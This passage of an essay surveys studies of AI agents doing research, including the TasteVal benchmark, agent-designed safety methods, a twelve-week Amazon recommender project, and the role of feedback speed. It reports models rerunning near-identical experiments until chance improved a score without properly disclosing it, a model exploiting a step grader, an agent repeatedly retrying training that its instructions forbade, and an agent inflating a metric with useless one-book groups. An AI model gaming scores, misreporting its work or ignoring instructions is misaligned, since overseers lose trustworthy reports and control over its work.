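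In a 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at the same problem in terms of information. When a long attempt ends in a single pass or fail, the model can learn at most this many bits from it:

$$I=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success. An attempt with even odds provides one bit, and one with a 10% chance provides 0.47. Next-word prediction provides some information with every word. Ord estimated that moving from next-word prediction to training on the success or failure of whole attempts cuts the information available per hour by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The table shows how the upper limit falls as attempts get longer.

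| Length of one attempt | Bits per hour, 50% success | Bits per hour, 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.9 |
| 40 hours | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 5 years | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from predicting the next word concerns grammar and trivia, while a pass or fail result concerns exactly what the developer wants. A detailed score also carries more than one bit. But running attempts in parallel doesn't reduce the resources needed per bit, because information and resource use both grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

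The obvious remedy is to reward intermediate steps, as RUDDER does by moving a final reward back to the decisions that changed the expected outcome. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one grader on people's judgements of every step in solutions to mathematics problems and another only on final answers. When each grader chose from many attempted solutions, the step-by-step grader picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems and the other for 72%. But DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards while developing its R1 model and given up on them, partly because a step is hard to define in general reasoning and partly because the model learns to exploit the grader.

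A grader can check a line of algebra immediately, but nobody could check in year 0 whether Marta was right to choose the sulphides. A grader could only have predicted it, so a step reward for choosing a research direction would be another early signal with the same biases as the others.

Agents can learn more from an experiment if they read its logs as well as its final score. Wen and colleagues contrast their agents with an evolutionary search that uses only scores. When an idea fails because training became unstable, such a search may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent can find the fault in the logs, change the settings and try again. They base this contrast on development runs, not a full comparison.

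### Choosing experiments within a fixed problem

So far, the best evidence that AI systems can choose experiments well comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks. The tasks are secret, but in a published example the researcher has to assemble 500 million tokens of training text from raw web pages in nine languages. The model under test describes each experiment in words and never writes code. A separate coding agent runs the experiment on one processor and reports the result, and the model then designs the next one. Each run has a budget of 40 hours of processor time.

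Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts worked on each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much processor time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

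The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final improvement over a naive solution was only about 14% greater than the experts'. These figures are consistent because scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so a model can reach the expert's final score early and gain little afterwards. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

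Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts with about half as many rounds of feedback, proposing about 24 experiments a run compared with their 49 or so. However, models may fit more into each round. Another model, Fable 5.1, often bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Extrapolating from one measure or the other therefore leads to very different conclusions.

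Two further experiments are relevant to how far thinking can replace running experiments. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and rules for stopping failing experiments. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the interval was from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. The result fits Sourbut's expectation that deliberation helps up to a point, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it.

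In the other, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the next score would equal the last) and the limit set by random variation in the experiments. Better prediction lets AI skip some experiments, but only those whose results it could already have worked out.

#### Whether this is taste

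Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. They measure only the last two, with the problem fixed in advance, so their test would not cover Marta's choice of the sulphides in year 0. People disagree about whether those two skills alone should be called research taste.

A sceptic could describe the models' work as optimisation, but the tasks may not have called for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most combined known techniques or tuned an existing recipe. The experts' submissions didn't contain an invention either. About 72% of them combined known techniques and 20% tuned an existing recipe.

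The tasks also provide a clear score within minutes, which real research seldom does. For four of them, the researchers ran a version in which the model knew its work would be scored but not how. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the lower figures also understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't see it.

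A more specific worry is that the models may judge evidence poorly. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, yet it scored 1.72. Jaffe and Sherburn had deliberately chosen tasks with little noise in the scoring, where repeating experiments matters less than it would in most laboratories.

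Most researchers use "taste" to include choosing and interpreting experiments, so the word fits here, but applying the result to choices of direction is questionable. Jaffe and Sherburn do this in an illustrative forecast, which assumes that skill at picking problems improves as fast as skill at picking experiments. One existing model gives a 51% chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI progress accelerate, and under that assumption their figures raise it to 88%. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation, and the benchmark doesn't test the assumption.

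### Agents that revise against people who couldn't

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic, where the work took place, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%.

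The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them, while the agents had many chances to revise theirs. On the four problems where a human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it. At their overall pace, they would have tested about 27 methods by then, whereas the researchers had supplied only about four ideas per problem. The agents' advantage seems to have come largely from the number of attempts and the feedback on each. This pattern doesn't suggest that their first guesses were better than the researchers'. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

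They also started 30 searches from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and found no clear difference in how well the agents did. The agents might choose directions as well as people do, or the starting direction might hardly matter when an agent can abandon it after an hour and a half. Marta can't abandon a direction that quickly, so she needs much more taste in choosing one.

In a study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four older methods and recovered 23%. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only the final result matters, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just a diverse set of attempts. But diversity can replace taste only when researchers can make many attempts, and a funder with money for two trials can't test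 150 drugs.

#### When quick results mislead

A quick test of a research idea is useful only if its result agrees with that of the slower test. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the idea badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

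Some ideas work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. An agent that tested it for 30 minutes might well discard it. Davidson thinks this is probably only a small obstacle to rapid AI progress, because companies seem to measure progress at large scale every few months. Even so, those companies would be learning from results that take months to arrive.

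The quick results have been more reliable in other cases. Chen and colleagues' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. In another test, an agent spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues worry more about failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each test would need many long runs. They expect slower progress on these failures than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

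### Inventing a method and picking a question

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a more open problem. They gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen.

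Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down, and adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this. Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing the same thing, though in fewer than 2% of the methods they tried. An agent learns nothing about its method from a score improved this way.

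The failure can't be due to taste alone. Newer models that had probably read the paper during training also fell short of its results, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it. The comparison is also harsh, because Owen and Bye picked a human project that had succeeded. Other researchers will have used as much computing power on techniques that failed and were never published. Low scores may not last long, either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are growing quickly and also getting harder to measure.

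The only direct test here of how well AI chooses research questions comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a way of answering it. Without knowing who had written the proposals, doctoral students and language models then compared them with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder.

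GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Almost all the models released in 2026 beat him more than half the time. They had learned to look for natural experiments, situations in which an accident or rule splits similar people or places into groups that researchers can compare. But the graders thought answering most of the models' questions would teach less than answering Snyder's.

This fits the idea that AI is better at methods than at choosing problems, plausibly because textbooks and referees explain why a design is sound, whereas a field takes years to learn which questions mattered. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on the quality of the questions, so the result may be weak evidence about the models. Snyder's papers had also already proved influential, while nobody had carried out any of the models' proposals. It would take years to find out whether any of their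 dull-looking questions would prove important.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Most of these experiments lasted a few days, but a project at Amazon lasted twelve weeks, which gives a better idea of whether agents keep learning from their results. Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) describes how engineers on the book-recommendation team had language models repeatedly change a training program, run it and keep the changes that helped. Two systems ran more than 220 experiments in total. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors in one system, and 6 to 52 minutes on a single processor in the other.

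Both systems succeeded by their own measures. The slow system suggested six books and was right if the customer's next purchase was one of them. Engineers had taken four weeks to reach a success rate of 3.79%, and the system raised it to 6.90%. The fast system sorted books into a hierarchy and raised a consistency score from 0.348 to 0.691 in the first phase of the project.

However, the agents often failed at the last step of the learning loop, which is changing a later choice. The fast system's instructions said that training for 100 passes through the data had already failed and told the agent not to try it again. It tried at least six more times, sometimes arguing that conditions were now different. The engineers gave the slow system a permanent record of its findings across ten weeks of work. Such records made the repetition less frequent but didn't stop it. Dividing the available time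 by the length of a round therefore gives only the maximum depth an AI researcher could reach. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggled to learn from experience in a test based on a complex board game.

The agents were also poor at changing direction. The slow system once spent five rounds on one approach without improving. A second agent, which intervened only when progress stalled, then advised it to stop adjusting the model and describe each book by the other books customers bought with it. Within three rounds, the success rate rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, the largest jump from any single instruction. In the fast system, people made these changes.

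The agents also didn't check whether the score was worth improving. The fast system raised its consistency score by splitting the books into a huge number of groups, many with only one book, which made the hierarchy useless. The engineers had to add limits and a second measure. A scientist who chases citations can make the same mistake, but she has years in which a colleague might point it out.

### Whether success follows the length of the loop

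| Study | Time per round | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sina, fast system | 6 to 52 minutes | A fixed score | Score nearly doubled |
| Chen and colleagues | About an hour and a half | Fixed scores | Beat human ideas that nobody revised |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | About two hours | A fixed score | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |
| Sina, slow system | 9 to 19 hours | A fixed score | 1.8 times the engineers' result |
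| Owen and Bye | 3,000 processor-hours for the whole project | A fixed score, with a new method | 15% of a published gain |
| Hall and Myers | No experiments | Graders' opinions | Better designs, weaker questions |

AI seems to do better where feedback is fast than where it is slow or missing, but the projects with fast feedback also had a fixed problem and a clear score, and any of the three could explain their success. Two of the comparisons come close to separating these explanations. Amazon's slow system took at least ten times as long per round as the fast one and still did well, although it also had more help. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score but left the experiments as quick as before, the models' efficiency roughly halved. When feedback takes no more than about a day, its clarity may therefore matter more than its speed. In a test described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026),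 five models had twelve hours to work on machine-learning problems and had to devise their own measures of success. All five fell below the target, which is consistent with this explanation.

The studies also differ in how strong the human competition was. Chen and colleagues' agents competed with researchers who had a few hours and no feedback, while Owen and Bye's models were compared with a published success and Hall and Myers's with a career of highly cited papers. Some of the apparent effect of loop length could come from this difference.

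A fairer test would change only the feedback delay. Someone could rerun *TasteVal* but withhold each result until the model had proposed ten more experiments. If the models lost their advantage over experts working under the same delay, fast feedback would explain it; otherwise, the models would have better judgement to begin with.

No such test could reproduce an eight-year wait, and AI would shorten some parts of Marta's wait more than others. Forty other groups spent part of it reading her paper, finding money and trying the material. If AI systems ran those groups, they might do the reading and planning within days. Someone would still have to make the samples and charge and discharge a battery thousands of times to see whether it lasts. Engineers can speed up ageing by heating a battery, but the result is another early signal, which they need to check against batteries that have aged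 at normal speed.
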